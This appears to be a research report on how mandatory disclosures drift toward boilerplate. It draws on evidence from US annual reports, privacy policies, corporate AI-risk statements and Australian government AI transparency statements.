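Only the worst agency stays vague, so readers can infer that it is the worst. Being partly vague doesn't hide a poor result either. Grossman's example is a seller who labels a box "at least six apples". Buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. Similarly, readers would take "we review at least half of flagged claims" to mean exactly half. If this held in practice, a ban on lying would make mandated disclosure unnecessary.

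### Where unravelling stops

Grossman assumes that checking a claim costs nothing. A diamond's weight is easy to check, but a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world" is too vague to verify. An agency's review rate is precise, but outsiders without access to its records can't check it either. The agency that reviews 10% could then publish 90% with little risk of being caught. Overseers would have no reason to believe any agency's figure, so the agency that does review 90% would gain nothing by publishing its rate.

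Overseers must also know that the agency has the information. Milgrom notes that in his basic model the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". Suppose five more agencies, with the same spread of rates, have never measured them and so publish nothing specific. Once the agencies at 90%, 70% and 50% have published, the vague group consists of these five, averaging 50%, and the two at 30% and 10%, so its overall average is about 41%. The agency at 30% now looks better if it stays vague, and unravelling stops there. An agency could also choose not to measure its review rate so that it has no figure to withhold.

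Finally, readers have to treat vagueness as bad news. Half of them might instead assume that a vague agency is average, at 50%, while the rest correctly infer 20%. The agency at 30% would then get an average estimate of 35% by staying vague, so it would have no reason to publish its real figure.

*Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2021) tested vague disclosure in a laboratory with 158 participants over 15 rounds. Senders saw a number from 0 to 5 and earned more if a reader guessed high, while readers earned more for accuracy. In one group, senders could report any range that contained the true number. A sender with a 2 typically reported "2 to 5". Some readers saw through this and guessed near the bottom of the range, but others guessed the middle, so guesses were too high on average.

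In the other group, senders had to report the exact number or nothing. The share who disclosed fell from 75% to 51.5%, but naive readers made smaller mistakes. The gain across all readers was statistically significant only when Deversi and colleagues excluded senders who had played badly. Readers became more sophisticated with practice, but they learned the true number after every round, and overseers of AI systems rarely get such feedback.

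A mandate rules out silence but may leave other ways to hide information. In the experiment in *Complex Disclosure*, senders had to tell the truth but could choose how complicated to make their reports. They chose complex reports more than half the time, and profited because readers made systematic mistakes. But complexity doesn't prove bad faith. Aghamolla and Smith (2022) point out in *Strategic complexity in disclosure* that managers sometimes use complex disclosures to hide information and sometimes to convey it.

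### A decision rule

An organisation that weighs only its own costs and benefits would write a specific sentence when:

chance of being read and checked × reward for credibility > drafting cost + expected liability

Each term is the difference between a specific sentence and a boilerplate one. The reward might be winning a contract or avoiding an inquiry. Expected liability is the chance of a loss multiplied by its size, and can include losses from revealing secrets. The figures below are invented and assume a 2% chance of a £1 million loss.

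| | Benefits agency, first year | Benefits agency, fifth year |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being read and checked | 50% | 5% |
| Reward for credibility | £200,000 | £200,000 |
| Expected reward | £100,000 | £10,000 |
| Extra drafting cost | £15,000 | £15,000 |
| Expected liability | £20,000 | £20,000 |
| Better choice for the agency | Specific: £100,000 exceeds £35,000 | Boilerplate: £10,000 is less than £35,000 |

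The agency's statement becomes vaguer even though neither its system nor its legal risk has changed. With these costs, being specific is worthwhile only if the chance of a check is at least 17.5%. Expected liability might also fall as fewer people read the statement, since they would be less likely to sue. But even with no liability, the drafting cost in the fifth year would exceed the expected reward.

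More checking can make a self-report less specific. An agency that keeps its promises mainly gains credit from a check, but one that often breaks them faces more liability as checks become more likely. It can respond by improving its practice or by weakening the promise.

The rule also treats the organisation as a single calculating author, but in practice several people write each statement, and some care about candour for its own sake while others just want to meet the deadline. Several forces will usually act at once, but the table shows what an overseer should find if each acted alone.

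| Force | Newly mandated disclosures | Long-mandated disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Few firm promises or figures where the legal risk is already clear | Sudden losses of detail after a lawsuit or new penalty |
| Secrecy | Gaps on data, methods and thresholds | The same gaps, with some older details released |
| Reuse of approved text | No effect, as there is nothing to reuse | Long unchanged passages, outdated facts and wording that cannot go out of date |
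| Shared drafters | Similar wording among clients of the same consultant | Similar wording across more organisations as a tool or consultant spreads |
| Imitation | Varied formats and content | Growing similarity, mostly in general passages |
| Symbolic compliance | Varied attempts to show effort | More about committees and policies, with no more about results |
| Inattentive readers | Detail while the launch attracts interest | Less detail, except where someone keeps asking |
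| Learning | Patchy figures and uneven answers | More figures and better explanations |
| Reputation and peer comparison | A few detailed leaders | Others catch up if readers compare them |
| Unravelling | The best performers publish figures first | Only the worst performers remain vague |

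## What happened to older mandatory disclosures?

Records of some older mandatory disclosures are good enough to measure drift directly. The best are the annual reports, called Form 10-Ks, that most US public companies file with the SEC. The SEC has required electronic filing since 1996, so researchers can compare each company's text year by year. Website privacy policies provide a second, patchier record.

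### Annual reports from 1996 to 2013

Dyer and colleagues analyzed 75,991 annual reports from 10,452 companies. The median report grew from about 23,000 words in 1996 to nearly 50,000 in 2013. The number of words in boilerplate sentences roughly tripled, as did the number in sentences recycled from the previous year. Sentences repeated word for word within the same report took up 800 words of the median report in 1996 and almost 3,300 in 2013. All three grew faster than the reports, so their share of the text rose.

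Changes in the companies explain little of this. After Dyer and colleagues controlled for size, debt, losses, number of business segments and other features, reports still grew by about 4% a year, boilerplate by 6% and verbatim repetition by nearly 10%. Specificity fell by 0.74 items per thousand words each year, which over 17 years adds up to about a quarter of the period's average of 52.

But the typical report still came to contain more specific facts, because reports more than doubled in length, which outweighed the drop in the density of names and figures. A rough calculation from the study's averages gives about 1,300 specific items in a typical 1996 report and 2,300 in a 2013 one.

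Dyer and colleagues used a statistical technique that sorts words into topics by how they tend to occur together. Of the 150 topics it found, three account for virtually all of the added text: the fair value of assets (about 4,300 extra words), internal financial controls (2,200) and risk factors (2,100). Text on each topic increased sharply when a new rule on it took effect, and no other topic shrank enough to offset the increase. The SEC's rules on controls and risk factors did not apply to a comparison group of non-American companies, whose 16,038 annual reports contained almost nothing on either topic before or after the rules took effect.

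| Type of text | Boilerplate | Recycled from last year | Specific items per 1,000 words | Informative numbers per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk factors | 29% | 86% | 14 | 1.3 |
| Internal controls | 87% | 90% | 26 | 4.3 |
| Fair value | 36% | 84% | 19 | 6.2 |
| Text not written for a particular disclosure rule | 23% | 65% | 54 | 18.9 |

A good part of the drift toward boilerplate in company reports between 1996 and 2013 came from regulators requiring new passages that contained few facts, rather than from older passages becoming vaguer. Regulators could also reverse the drift. The median length of text on internal controls peaked at 3,900 words in 2006, then fell to about 2,100 after the audit regulator let auditors combine two separate reports into one.

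Companies with the steadiest share prices had the least risk to report, and had written little about it before the SEC required them to. Their new risk sections contained more boilerplate and repetition than those of volatile companies, and fewer numbers. Fair value disclosures turned out better, since companies with few intangible assets, for which the topic matters less, mostly wrote less about it.

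In *Discussion of “The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure”*, Miller (2017) warns against drawing strong conclusions from any single finding in such a broad study. Dyer and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether readers learned less from the later reports.

Brown and Tucker's study is closer to a test of decay because it follows one established section, the management discussion, from 1997 to 2006. They found that companies revised the discussion less and less from year to year, even as it grew longer. Share prices also responded less to revisions over time, while analysts' earnings forecasts showed no relationship to the revisions at any point.

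### When voluntary risk warnings became compulsory

Risk factor disclosures are the closest precedent for frontier safety frameworks, which developers also published voluntarily before California required them. In 1995, Congress gave companies a legal reason to describe their risks by offering some protection from lawsuits over incorrect forecasts if the forecasts came with "meaningful cautionary statements". Ten years later, the SEC made risk factors compulsory for most public companies.

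In *Carrot or Stick?* (2014, published in a law journal in 2016), Nelson and Pritchard examined how companies responded to the two rules. They estimated each company's chance of facing a securities fraud lawsuit, then followed 181 high-risk and 112 low-risk companies from 1996 to 2010. The high-risk companies' median risk discussion began growing before disclosure became mandatory, rising steadily from 265 words in 1996 to 6,602 in 2010. The low-risk median never passed 600 words while disclosure was voluntary, then rose sharply in 2005. Low-risk companies still typically wrote less than half as much as high-risk companies after that, but their text became easier to read.

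The evidence on copying is less encouraging. Nelson and Pritchard measured the overlap between two texts as the number of three-word sequences found in both, divided by the number found in either. Risk sections by different companies had an average overlap of only 0.02. A company's own sections in consecutive years had a median overlap of 0.61 in the high-risk group and 0.77 in the low-risk group. The low-risk companies' overlap dropped in 2005, as they drafted new text to comply with the mandate, but quickly returned to its old level.

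Nelson and Pritchard conclude that the mandate led low-risk companies to revise their text more each year, which closed the gap with high-risk companies. Their yearly medians suggest instead that low-risk companies wrote one fresh draft and then went back to copying. If so, the gap probably closed partly because high-risk companies had started to revise less. Either way, the mandate left low-risk companies with much fuller disclosures than they had published voluntarily.

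Nelson and Pritchard also found that companies wrote more about risk when their chance of being sued rose, but did not cut anything when it fell. They had expected this, because keeping an old warning does a company almost no harm unless it is obviously obsolete, such as a 2001 warning about the "Year 2000" computer bug. Old warnings can therefore dilute risk sections even if nobody intends to hide anything.

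Courts have pushed in the other direction. Nelson and Pritchard cite a 2004 case against Baxter, in which the court objected that the company's "cautionary language remained fixed even as the risks changed". Such language was not enough to earn legal protection. (This is the same Baxter that strengthened its warning about an infusion pump a few years later.)

The mandate also affected what companies published outside the risk section. Huang, Shen and Zang (2018), in *The Unintended Benefit of the Risk Factor Mandate of 2005*, point out that a compulsory risk section may count as the cautionary language that protects forecasts. According to a summary by the researchers' university, HKUST (2022), companies that had disclosed no risks before the mandate issued more forward-looking statements after it, because their managers saw less danger of being sued. Even a dull risk section might therefore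 have led companies to give investors more information elsewhere.

### Evidence that the filings still inform readers

Repetitive risk sections can still inform readers. Nelson and Pritchard tested whether companies with longer risk sections than expected went on to have more volatile share prices. Before 2005, this was true only of the high-risk companies. Under the mandate, it was true of both groups, with no significant difference between them. Other research they summarise, on filings from 2005 to 2008, also found that longer risk sections preceded greater volatility. It found that companies gave more space to the types of risk they were most exposed to, so the sections reflected real differences between businesses.

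Length is a crude signal, though. An investor might learn from it that a company is risky, but not which of its factories is likely to close. More specific text appears to be more useful. According to a summary by Dyer and colleagues, Hope and colleagues found that specific risk sections produced larger market reactions and helped analysts assess risk.

Much of the favourable evidence on risk-factor disclosures comes from the first years of the mandate. Beatty, Cheng and Zhang note in *Are Risk Factor Disclosures Still Relevant?* that most academic studies used data from before the 2008 financial crisis, and suggest this might explain why academics and regulators disagree about how well risk sections work. A study of a requirement's first three or four years would miss any later decline. A later review of 50 large companies by the Investor Responsibility Research Center Institute, reported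 in Help Net Security's *The corporate risk factor disclosure landscape*, found their risk sections typically vague and repetitive, but did not establish whether they had ever been better.

The strongest evidence that filings kept their value comes from Cohen and colleagues, who ranked companies by how much each annual or quarterly report from 1995 to 2014 differed from the one for the same period a year earlier. An investor who bought shares in the companies that changed their text least, and bet against those that changed it most, would have earned an extra 0.34% to 0.58% a month, or up to 7% a year. Using only changes to the risk section, the gain was more than 22% a year. About 86% of all changes were negative in tone, and changes also predicted bankruptcies.

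Cohen and colleagues therefore reject Brown and Tucker's view that a weak price response means a less useful report. Two further results suggest that investors overlook the information at first. The delayed price movement was smaller when more investors had downloaded both the new report and the previous year's, which suggests that some were comparing the two. Investors also handled changes better when the text pointed them out with phrases such as "compared to last year".

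Quarterly reports may also spare readers from searching a long section for new information, because companies have to update their risk factors in these reports only when something material has changed. *The Information Content of Risk Factor Disclosures in Quarterly Reports* found that companies with such updates had lower share returns around the filing date than companies without them. Investors seem to have noticed the bad news promptly.

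The two sides disagree less than they appear to. If most of a report repeats last year's approved wording, an edit is a sign that someone had a reason to make it. Repetition can therefore make the remaining changes more informative, at least to a reader who has both versions and the software to compare them. By Cohen and colleagues' count, the average number of edits per annual report rose more than twelvefold over about two decades. Average length rose about sixfold, a much steeper increase than in Dyer and colleagues' medians. Brown and Tucker examined one section over a shorter period and corrected for its length, so their result and Cohen and colleagues' could both be right.

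Still, a disclosure should do more than help predict share prices. Alert investors could take Baxter's edit about its infusion pump as a warning of trouble, but a regulator could not have learned from it how many pumps had failed.

### Privacy policies before and after the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, took effect in May 2018. It lists what organisations must tell people about the use of their personal data and requires clear and plain language. *The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR* (Linden, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2020) compared earlier and later versions of 6,278 English-language privacy policies from inside and outside the EU. The policies became considerably longer, but they also covered more of the practices the law requires organisations to disclose, and on average they became more specific. But many policies mentioned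 more practices while describing them less precisely.

This is better than what happened when American companies first had to write about risk, perhaps because the GDPR requires specific information, such as who receives the data, while the SEC let each company choose which risks to describe. However, Linden and colleagues studied the policies only about a year after the law took effect, so they could show that a new mandate improved the text but not that the improvement lasted.

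*Privacy Policies over Time* (Amos, Acar and colleagues, 2021) covers more than a million archived policies from over 130,000 websites, spanning two decades. In that time, the policies doubled in length and their median reading level rose by a full school grade. Most of those years came before the GDPR, so policies can grow longer and harder to read without a new mandate of that kind.

Amos and colleagues also had independent evidence of what the disclosers were doing, which most studies of company filings lack. Other researchers had already measured how websites track their visitors. Amos and colleagues compared those measurements with the policies and found that websites had consistently failed to disclose common tracking technologies. Counting boilerplate phrases or names in the policies could not have revealed these omissions.

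### How far the comparison with AI goes

The American experience suggests that the emptiest AI disclosures will come from agencies with little to report. An Australian agency whose only AI is an office assistant such as Microsoft 365 Copilot resembles a low-risk company in 2005. It has to publish a statement anyway, so its text will probably be generic even if it is hiding nothing. An agency that uses AI to make decisions about people doesn't have that excuse, and an average across all agencies would hide the difference between the two.

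The second and third versions of an AI disclosure should be better evidence of drift toward boilerplate than the first. Low-risk companies had to write new text in 2005, and only their later filings showed whether they would keep revising it.

Financial readers, however, have a much stronger motive to look for changes than readers of AI transparency statements do. An investment fund can profit from spotting one altered sentence in a risk section, while nobody earns money by noticing that a government department has dropped a promise. Even so, Cohen and colleagues cite an estimate that investors download the average annual report from the SEC's website only 28 times immediately after its release. If investors miss important edits, readers of AI transparency statements will probably miss more.

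The legal incentives also differ. American securities law protects a company's forecasts if the company gives specific, current warnings, and shareholders' lawyers test those warnings in court. An Australian agency gets no comparable protection for writing a detailed transparency statement. California's penalties for false statements about frontier frameworks encourage caution, whereas the protection for forecasts encourages companies to say more.

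AI systems change faster than most of the risks in an annual report. A warning that a retailer depends on its senior managers can stay accurate for ten years, but a description of which model an agency uses, or what a developer's most capable system can do, may be wrong within months. Sentences that reuse wording from the year before make up about two thirds of the median American annual report, and much of that wording may still be true. The same rate of reuse in an AI disclosure would be more worrying, because the unchanged sentences are more likely to describe a system the organisation has already replaced.

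## Are company statements about AI risk becoming generic?

Few companies wrote anything about AI risk before 2023, so their statements have had little time to become generic. Jaworski and Sutton built the largest British dataset from 9,821 annual reports that 1,362 listed companies published between 2020 and early 2026. The share of reports that mention AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025. The share with substantive text, meaning text that describes a specific mechanism of harm and a concrete response, rose from 0.3% to 4.3%.

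### How the British grading worked

Software first searched the reports for terms such as "machine learning" or "ChatGPT" and kept each match with the two paragraphs on either side. That left 24,189 passages, which the language model Gemini 3 Flash classified in two stages. It first labelled each passage by subject: the company's current use of AI, a risk from AI, an AI supplier, a harm that AI had already caused, or AI in general. A passage counted as a risk only if it described AI as the source of the danger, so a sentence on AI next to a sentence on hackers did not qualify. In the second stage, the model sorted the risks into ten categories and graded each passage as boilerplate, moderate or substantive.

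The boilerplate grade, which only 11% of the 2025 reports that mentioned AI risk received, understates how much of the text is generic. In the model's instructions, "AI regulation may affect our compliance obligations" is an example of a moderate statement because it names an area of risk, but almost any company could print it unchanged. A substantive statement might say that the company had set aside £5 million to bring three systems into line with the EU's AI Act by a given date.

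Each report received the grade that most of its risk passages had, with ties going to the higher grade. A bank's report with one excellent passage and three moderate ones therefore counts as moderate, so the 4.3% understates how many reports contain something specific. The rule also exaggerates decline, because a company that keeps its one substantive passage and adds two moderate ones the next year gets a lower grade.

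Jaworski and Sutton checked the first stage against one person's labels for 474 passages from 15 companies. The model found 97% of the passages that the person had labelled as risks, and 82% of the passages it labelled as risks were risks. These scores somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because the check included a second look only at passages where the person and the model disagreed, which could only move the answers toward the model's. The passages also came from large companies' reports of 2023 and 2024, so the scores are little evidence of the model's accuracy for small companies or earlier years. The paper gives no figure for agreement with a human reader on the three-level grading, on which the main finding depends.

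### A steady tenth

Dividing the share of substantive reports by the share that mention AI risk shows whether the typical risk disclosure got worse. The counts and last column in this table are calculated from the published percentages, so most are approximate.

| Year of publication | Reports that mention AI risk | As a share of all reports | Substantive, as a share of all reports | Substantive, as a share of those that mention AI risk |
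|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 28 | 2.8% | 0.3% | 11% |
| 2021 | 56 | 4.2% | 0.6% | 14% |
| 2022 | 89 | 4.8% | 0.9% | 18% |
| 2023 | 187 | 9.8% | 1.2% | 12% |
| 2024 | 556 | 30.4% | 3.3% | 11% |
| 2025 | 643 | 41.2% | 4.3% | 10% |

The 2022 peak is based on about 16 substantive reports, too few to show that quality has fallen since. From 2023 on, the number of reports mentioning AI risk more than tripled, while the share of them that were substantive stayed close to a tenth. Jaworski and Sutton emphasise that the gap between all risk mentions and substantive ones widened from 2.5 to 36.9 percentage points, but that gap has to widen when more reports mention AI risk and the substantive share stays the same. The result is dilution at most, since 2025 had 576 thinner reports alongside 67 substantive ones, but a report that mentioned AI risk was about as likely to be substantive as in 2020.

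The share of reports with a passage about AI that described no use, risk, supplier or harm also grew, from 12% in 2020 to more than half in 2025. Yet reports whose only AI passages were this general stayed at 5–7% of the total, which suggests that companies added vague text without removing the more specific text.

A steady average can also hide large changes, because the mix of companies differed from year to year. Suppose all 187 of the 2023 reports were followed by 2024 reports that still mentioned AI risk, and the other 369 reports in 2024 came from newcomers. The share of substantive reports among the returning companies must then have risen from 12% to about 22% if 5% of the newcomers' reports were substantive, or fallen to about 3% if 15% were. Jaworski and Sutton's published averages are consistent with both cases.

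### The same rise in American filings

American companies took up the subject at almost exactly the same pace. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 annual 10-K filings for a list of AI terms. The share of companies that mentioned AI in the section on risk factors rose from 4% in filings for 2020 to 43% in filings for 2024, most of which came out in early 2025. The researchers checked 385 matches by hand and found only two that had nothing to do with AI, but the keyword search could not distinguish useful warnings from empty ones.

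The analysis covered 444 sentences from the 2024 filings of 50 companies. Ten were the largest listed American technology companies, 20 were chosen at random, and 20 had mentioned AI as a risk for the first time that year without describing it as part of their business. Most of the text concerned legal risks, such as the cost of complying with new laws, and competitive risks, such as falling behind rivals. Technology companies tended to blame dangers to society on other people's misuse of AI and seldom on their own design choices. When they discussed the limits of their systems, they usually did so in hypothetical terms. Meta, for example, wrote that there was "no assurance that the usage of AI will enhance our products".

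Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found boilerplate in all three groups, but also some better disclosures. For example, the consultancy Cognizant explained that it has to pay to test new AI applications for security, accuracy and bias, and that this could reduce its profits. The researchers acknowledge that they did not systematically measure how common boilerplate was. They also read only one year's filings closely, so their study can't show whether boilerplate became more common over time.

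A newer study, *The AI Disclosure Paradox* (Karasan, 2026), does measure change, but in a different quality: how often large American companies say what they are actually doing with AI. A passage counted only if it named a technology and an application, such as routing customer requests, and said the company was already using it. In annual reports, such passages rose from 31 per 100 reports in 2017–2022 to 126 in 2023–2025. All passages about AI rose faster, from 120 to 843, so the share describing real use fell from 26% to 15%. This is a clearer case of dilution than the British one, because specific passages became more common but made up a smaller share of what companies wrote about AI. Across all types of filing, the share settled at 12–14% from 2023 to 2025.

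The passages that did not qualify are not all empty, since they would include any precise warning about a future risk. Karasan also did not follow a fixed set of companies. Karasan's language model missed almost half of the passages that described real use, so Karasan corrected the totals using 1,000 hand-checked passages. The correction raised the estimated share in both periods, but the share still fell by about half. If Gemini made similar mistakes with the British reports, the 4.3% figure could be quite inaccurate and the trend still roughly right.

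### What companies change after something goes wrong

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a study of the same companies over time. It compares 1,901 incidents in which an AI system did harm with the filings that the companies involved made before and afterwards. For half of the incidents, the company did not disclose that type of risk either before or after. The share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026.

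In 845 cases, the company had warned of the type of risk that later occurred, and it warned of that type again in its next filing. Few companies rewrote the warning, although the event gave them an obvious reason to.

| What the company did in its next filing | Share of the 845 cases |
|---|---|
| Left the passage unchanged | 45% |
| Revised it without adding anything about that type of risk | 44% |
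| Added information about the type of risk | 8% |
| Named the technology, product or harm in the incident | 2.7% |
| Reported the incident itself | 1.2% |

Tesla made one of the rare specific revisions when it named its Full Self-Driving feature in its July 2022 filing, after a fatal crash. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) used a separate method to trace 307 incidents at 21 companies. According to Allmendinger and colleagues, they found that companies disclosed the specific incident in only 1.3% of cases. Such disclosures are also rare among British companies. Jaworski and Sutton used a model that labelled passages in seven of the 9,821 reports as describing harm that AI had caused, but when the researchers read these passages, they found that only four of the reports described a real incident.

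Leaving a passage unchanged is sometimes reasonable. Five companies account for three quarters of the 1,901 incidents, and a misleading image in Google's search results is trivial next to Alphabet's revenue. But a filing that describes a risk as hypothetical after it has happened can mislead investors. The 44% of cases with an unspecific revision are also hard to excuse as inertia, because somebody edited the text.

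### What the SEC asked for

American regulators complained about generic AI text almost as soon as it appeared. Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, warned companies against boilerplate on AI in early 2024, according to the National Law Review. That June, Gerding (2024), who ran the SEC's corporate finance division, wrote in *The State of Disclosure Review* that staff reviewing filings would look for "tailored, rather than boilerplate" accounts of material risks, and discussion of a company's own use of AI "rather than generic buzz". Bloomberg Law's *SEC Warns Companies Against ‘Boilerplate’ Disclosures on AI* (2024) reported that Cicely LaMothe, a deputy director in the division, repeated the message before the 2025 reporting season. Staff also wrote to individual companies. Mogilevich, Ho and Bee, in *SEC Comment Letter Trend*, counted at least 92 comments on AI in a sample of letters since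 2021.

None of this was a rule, and Gerding's statement expressly has no legal force. In December 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee asked for firmer guidelines that would have companies define what they mean by AI, explain how the board oversees it and report on important uses. The committee cited a "lack of consistency" in current disclosures, according to Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Paul Atkins, Gensler's successor, rejected the idea at the same meeting because, he said, existing rules already cover material information, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Chairman Atkins Spurns AI Reporting Push for Companies* (2025).

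Atkins objects to the amount of generic text. In February 2026, he and a senior official called risk sections excessively long and defensive and suggested a standard set of baseline risks as one remedy, according to JD Supra's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities* (2026). If companies no longer had to write out the risks they all share, any risks they added would stand out more, but they might not add any. Meanwhile, companies still face the threat of enforcement. The SEC's enforcement chief, David Woodcock, said in October 2026 that the agency was examining what AI companies tell investors, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026).

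The 2024 requests had no obvious effect on the mix of text. Most annual reports for 2024 appeared after Gerding and LaMothe spoke, but in Karasan's data the share of passages about real use in 2025 was no higher than the narrow range of the previous two years. There is no comparison group, so nobody can say what companies would have written without the requests. Cybersecurity is a discouraging precedent. In research that Allmendinger and colleagues summarise, companies that warned of cyber risk were more likely to suffer breaches later, but the link weakened after the SEC issued guidance in 2011, because companies began to include the warning regardless of their exposure.

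### Why so much of the text is thin

Jaworski and Sutton suggest four explanations, which could all be partly true. The first is that governance is immature, so boards have recognised the risk but have no controls to describe yet. If so, disclosures should improve with experience. The substantive share has not risen in three years, which counts against this explanation, but an influx of inexperienced companies could be masking progress among the others. Grouping companies by years since they first mentioned AI risk would show whether this is happening, and Jaworski and Sutton have released the classified passages needed to do this.

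Annual reports may also be a poor medium for detail about a new kind of risk, but that can't be the whole explanation, since 67 British reports gave such detail in 2025. Securities documents can be direct when AI is the core of the business. Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026). The medium does limit which risks appear at all. Allmendinger and colleagues found no matching disclosure for 98% of incidents that harmed society at large, such as disinformation, which rarely cost investors money, compared with 33% for failures of the system itself.

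When companies name a type of risk but leave out an incident in which it came true, they may fear liability or sincerely believe the incident was too small to matter. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could compare how companies disclose incidents of similar cost with and without a pending lawsuit. They could also check vague filings against companies' internal risk registers to see whether a company is withholding detail or has none to publish.

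The last explanation is signalling, in which companies mention AI to look alert or modern. *Strategic AI disclosures and legitimacy*, a study of 80 large British companies from 2020 to 2023, interprets their AI text as a mixture of self-promotion and self-defence. In the American filings for 2024, 26% of companies listed AI as a risk without mentioning it in the description of their business. That looks like signalling, although a bank can suffer from AI-enabled fraud without using any AI. There is also evidence that what companies say about AI reflects what they do. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Firms Disclose About Their Use of AI* (2024), companies with more AI-skilled employees were more likely to disclose AI information, and those that did went on to grow faster. That research concerns the use of AI, where companies have good news to report. A similar test for risk would check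 whether the companies with the most specific warnings are the most exposed.

A change in British rules will soon provide a partial test. For financial years that begin in 2026 or later, boards that follow the UK Corporate Governance Code must declare whether their most important internal controls worked. Companies that already have AI controls but haven't described them could be more specific in their next reports, while reports from companies that still have to build the controls would improve slowly or not at all. Companies on AIM, London's market for smaller firms, fall outside the Code and would be the natural comparison group, but only about 11 of their 171 reports in 2025 mentioned AI risk.

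## What do Australia's AI transparency statements reveal?

Unlike listed companies, most Australian government agencies must describe their approach to AI whether or not they consider it important, and they all answer the same questions. Swift's *APS AI Tracker* (2025), a public archive, has kept daily copies of their statements since November 2025, which makes the statements unusually easy to check for drift.

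### The duty to publish

According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Implementation*, the first binding version of the national AI policy took effect on 1 September 2024. Outside defence and intelligence, it applies to all non-corporate Commonwealth entities, the departments and agencies that are legally part of the national government. It encourages, but does not require, corporate bodies, which have a separate legal identity, to comply. Each agency bound by the policy had to publish a transparency statement and appoint an accountable official for AI.

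The Digital Transformation Agency's original standard required agencies to explain why they use AI or are considering it, and to sort their uses into broad types such as "workplace productivity". They also had to describe how they monitor their systems, protect the public and comply with the law and the policy. Statements also had to cover any use in which the public might interact directly with AI, or be significantly affected by it, without human review. Agencies must review their statements at least once a year, and sooner if their approach changes or the text becomes inaccurate.

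The Digital Transformation Agency revised the standard in December 2025, when a second version of the policy took effect. It now asks agencies separately whether the public may interact with AI and whether AI may significantly affect the public, and agencies can no longer skip either question on the grounds that a person reviews the results. The new policy also requires agencies to keep a register of certain AI uses and assess their impact every year, but agencies do not have to publish the register or the assessments.

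Agencies face no penalty for publishing a poor statement or failing to publish one. *AI transparency in practice*, an audit by three legal researchers, adds that Australian courts are traditionally reluctant to let people sue over a breach of government policy, as opposed to legislation. Fear of penalties under the policy therefore can't explain why some statements are vague, although an agency might still worry about revealing that it had broken a law.

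### How many statements are missing?

Fifty-five bodies met the February 2025 deadline, according to the technology magazine Information Age. *AI transparency in Government leaderboard*, a review by the law firm Mallesons, put compliance at 60%. Six months later, Bello y Villarino, Sinclair and Weatherall (2025) reported in *Most Australian government agencies aren’t transparent about how they use AI* that they had looked for statements from 224 bodies and found 29 easily and 101 after a deeper search.

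They then expanded this work into the full audit, which covers 110 statements. By June 2026, the APS AI Tracker's *How the Australian Government talks about its use of AI* listed 112. The totals are similar, but the estimates of how many statements are missing differ.

| Who counted | Bodies considered | Statements found | Statements missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, November 2025 | 173 | 101 | 72 |
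| *AI transparency in practice*, August to November 2025 | 208, some clearly exempt | 110 | 30 from bodies that the policy might bind |
| Digital Transformation Agency, November 2025 | 92 | 92 | None |
| APS AI Tracker, June 2026 | 126, including 11 exempt | 112 | 3 |

The main disagreement is over which bodies the policy binds. The Digital Transformation Agency gave the auditors a list of 92 and regarded all of them as compliant. It considers the 30 bodies the auditors counted as missing to be out of scope, according to the ADM+S Centre's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026). It has a point about at least one of them, the National Disability Insurance Agency, which the policy only encourages to publish a statement, as Information Age reported.

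But the official list had errors of its own. It credited a statement to the Australian National Preventive Health Agency, which ceased operations in 2014. It also left out the Australian Skills Quality Authority, which the Digital Transformation Agency's online register, *Australian Government AI transparency statements*, now lists among the bodies with mandatory statements.

An agency can lack a statement without concealing anything. The auditors could not find one from the Safety, Rehabilitation and Compensation Commission (SRCC), which has no staff of its own. In June 2026 the SRCC (2026) published a statement explaining that it uses the systems of another agency, Comcare, and follows Comcare's statement. Pan and colleagues' figure of 72 is therefore best read as an upper limit.

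Few agencies had followed the advice to link to their statement from the main menu of their website. The register, which did not exist when the auditors began, should make the statements much easier to find. But the Digital Transformation Agency does not validate the statements it lists, so an agency can be listed with a statement that leaves out required information.

### What the statements contain

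Half of the statements in Pan and colleagues' collection, AITS-101, have fewer than 498 words, about a ninth of the length of a typical mobile-app privacy policy. The researchers sorted the text by subject, and the table compares their results with the original standard's requirements.

| Subject | Statements that cover it | Average passages per statement | Required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with laws and policies | 100% | 8.2 | Yes |
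| Date or frequency of updates | 98% | 3.0 | Yes |
| Contact details | 94% | 1.7 | Yes |
| Monitoring and safeguards | 92% | 3.6 | Yes |
| Type of AI use | 91% | 3.4 | Yes |
| Area of work in which the agency uses AI | 80% | 2.8 | Yes |
| Reasons for using AI | 79% | 1.7 | Yes |
| Effects on the public | 74% | 1.6 | Yes |
| Definition of AI | 41% | 0.7 | No |

Agencies wrote five times as many passages about compliance as about effects on the public. About a quarter of agencies did not mention effects on the public, even to say that there were none. Pan and colleagues do not regard this as a failure of the policy. They think the statements show who is responsible for AI and what limits an agency sets, but that a reader who wants technical assurance needs something else.

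The *AI transparency in practice* audit is more critical. From five of the 110 statements, the auditors could not tell whether the agency was using AI. The eSafety Commissioner, for example, wrote that it "may employ AI across various corporate and enabling functions", which could describe current practice or a plan. Among agencies that used AI, eight did not mention an accountable official and seven did not address human oversight.

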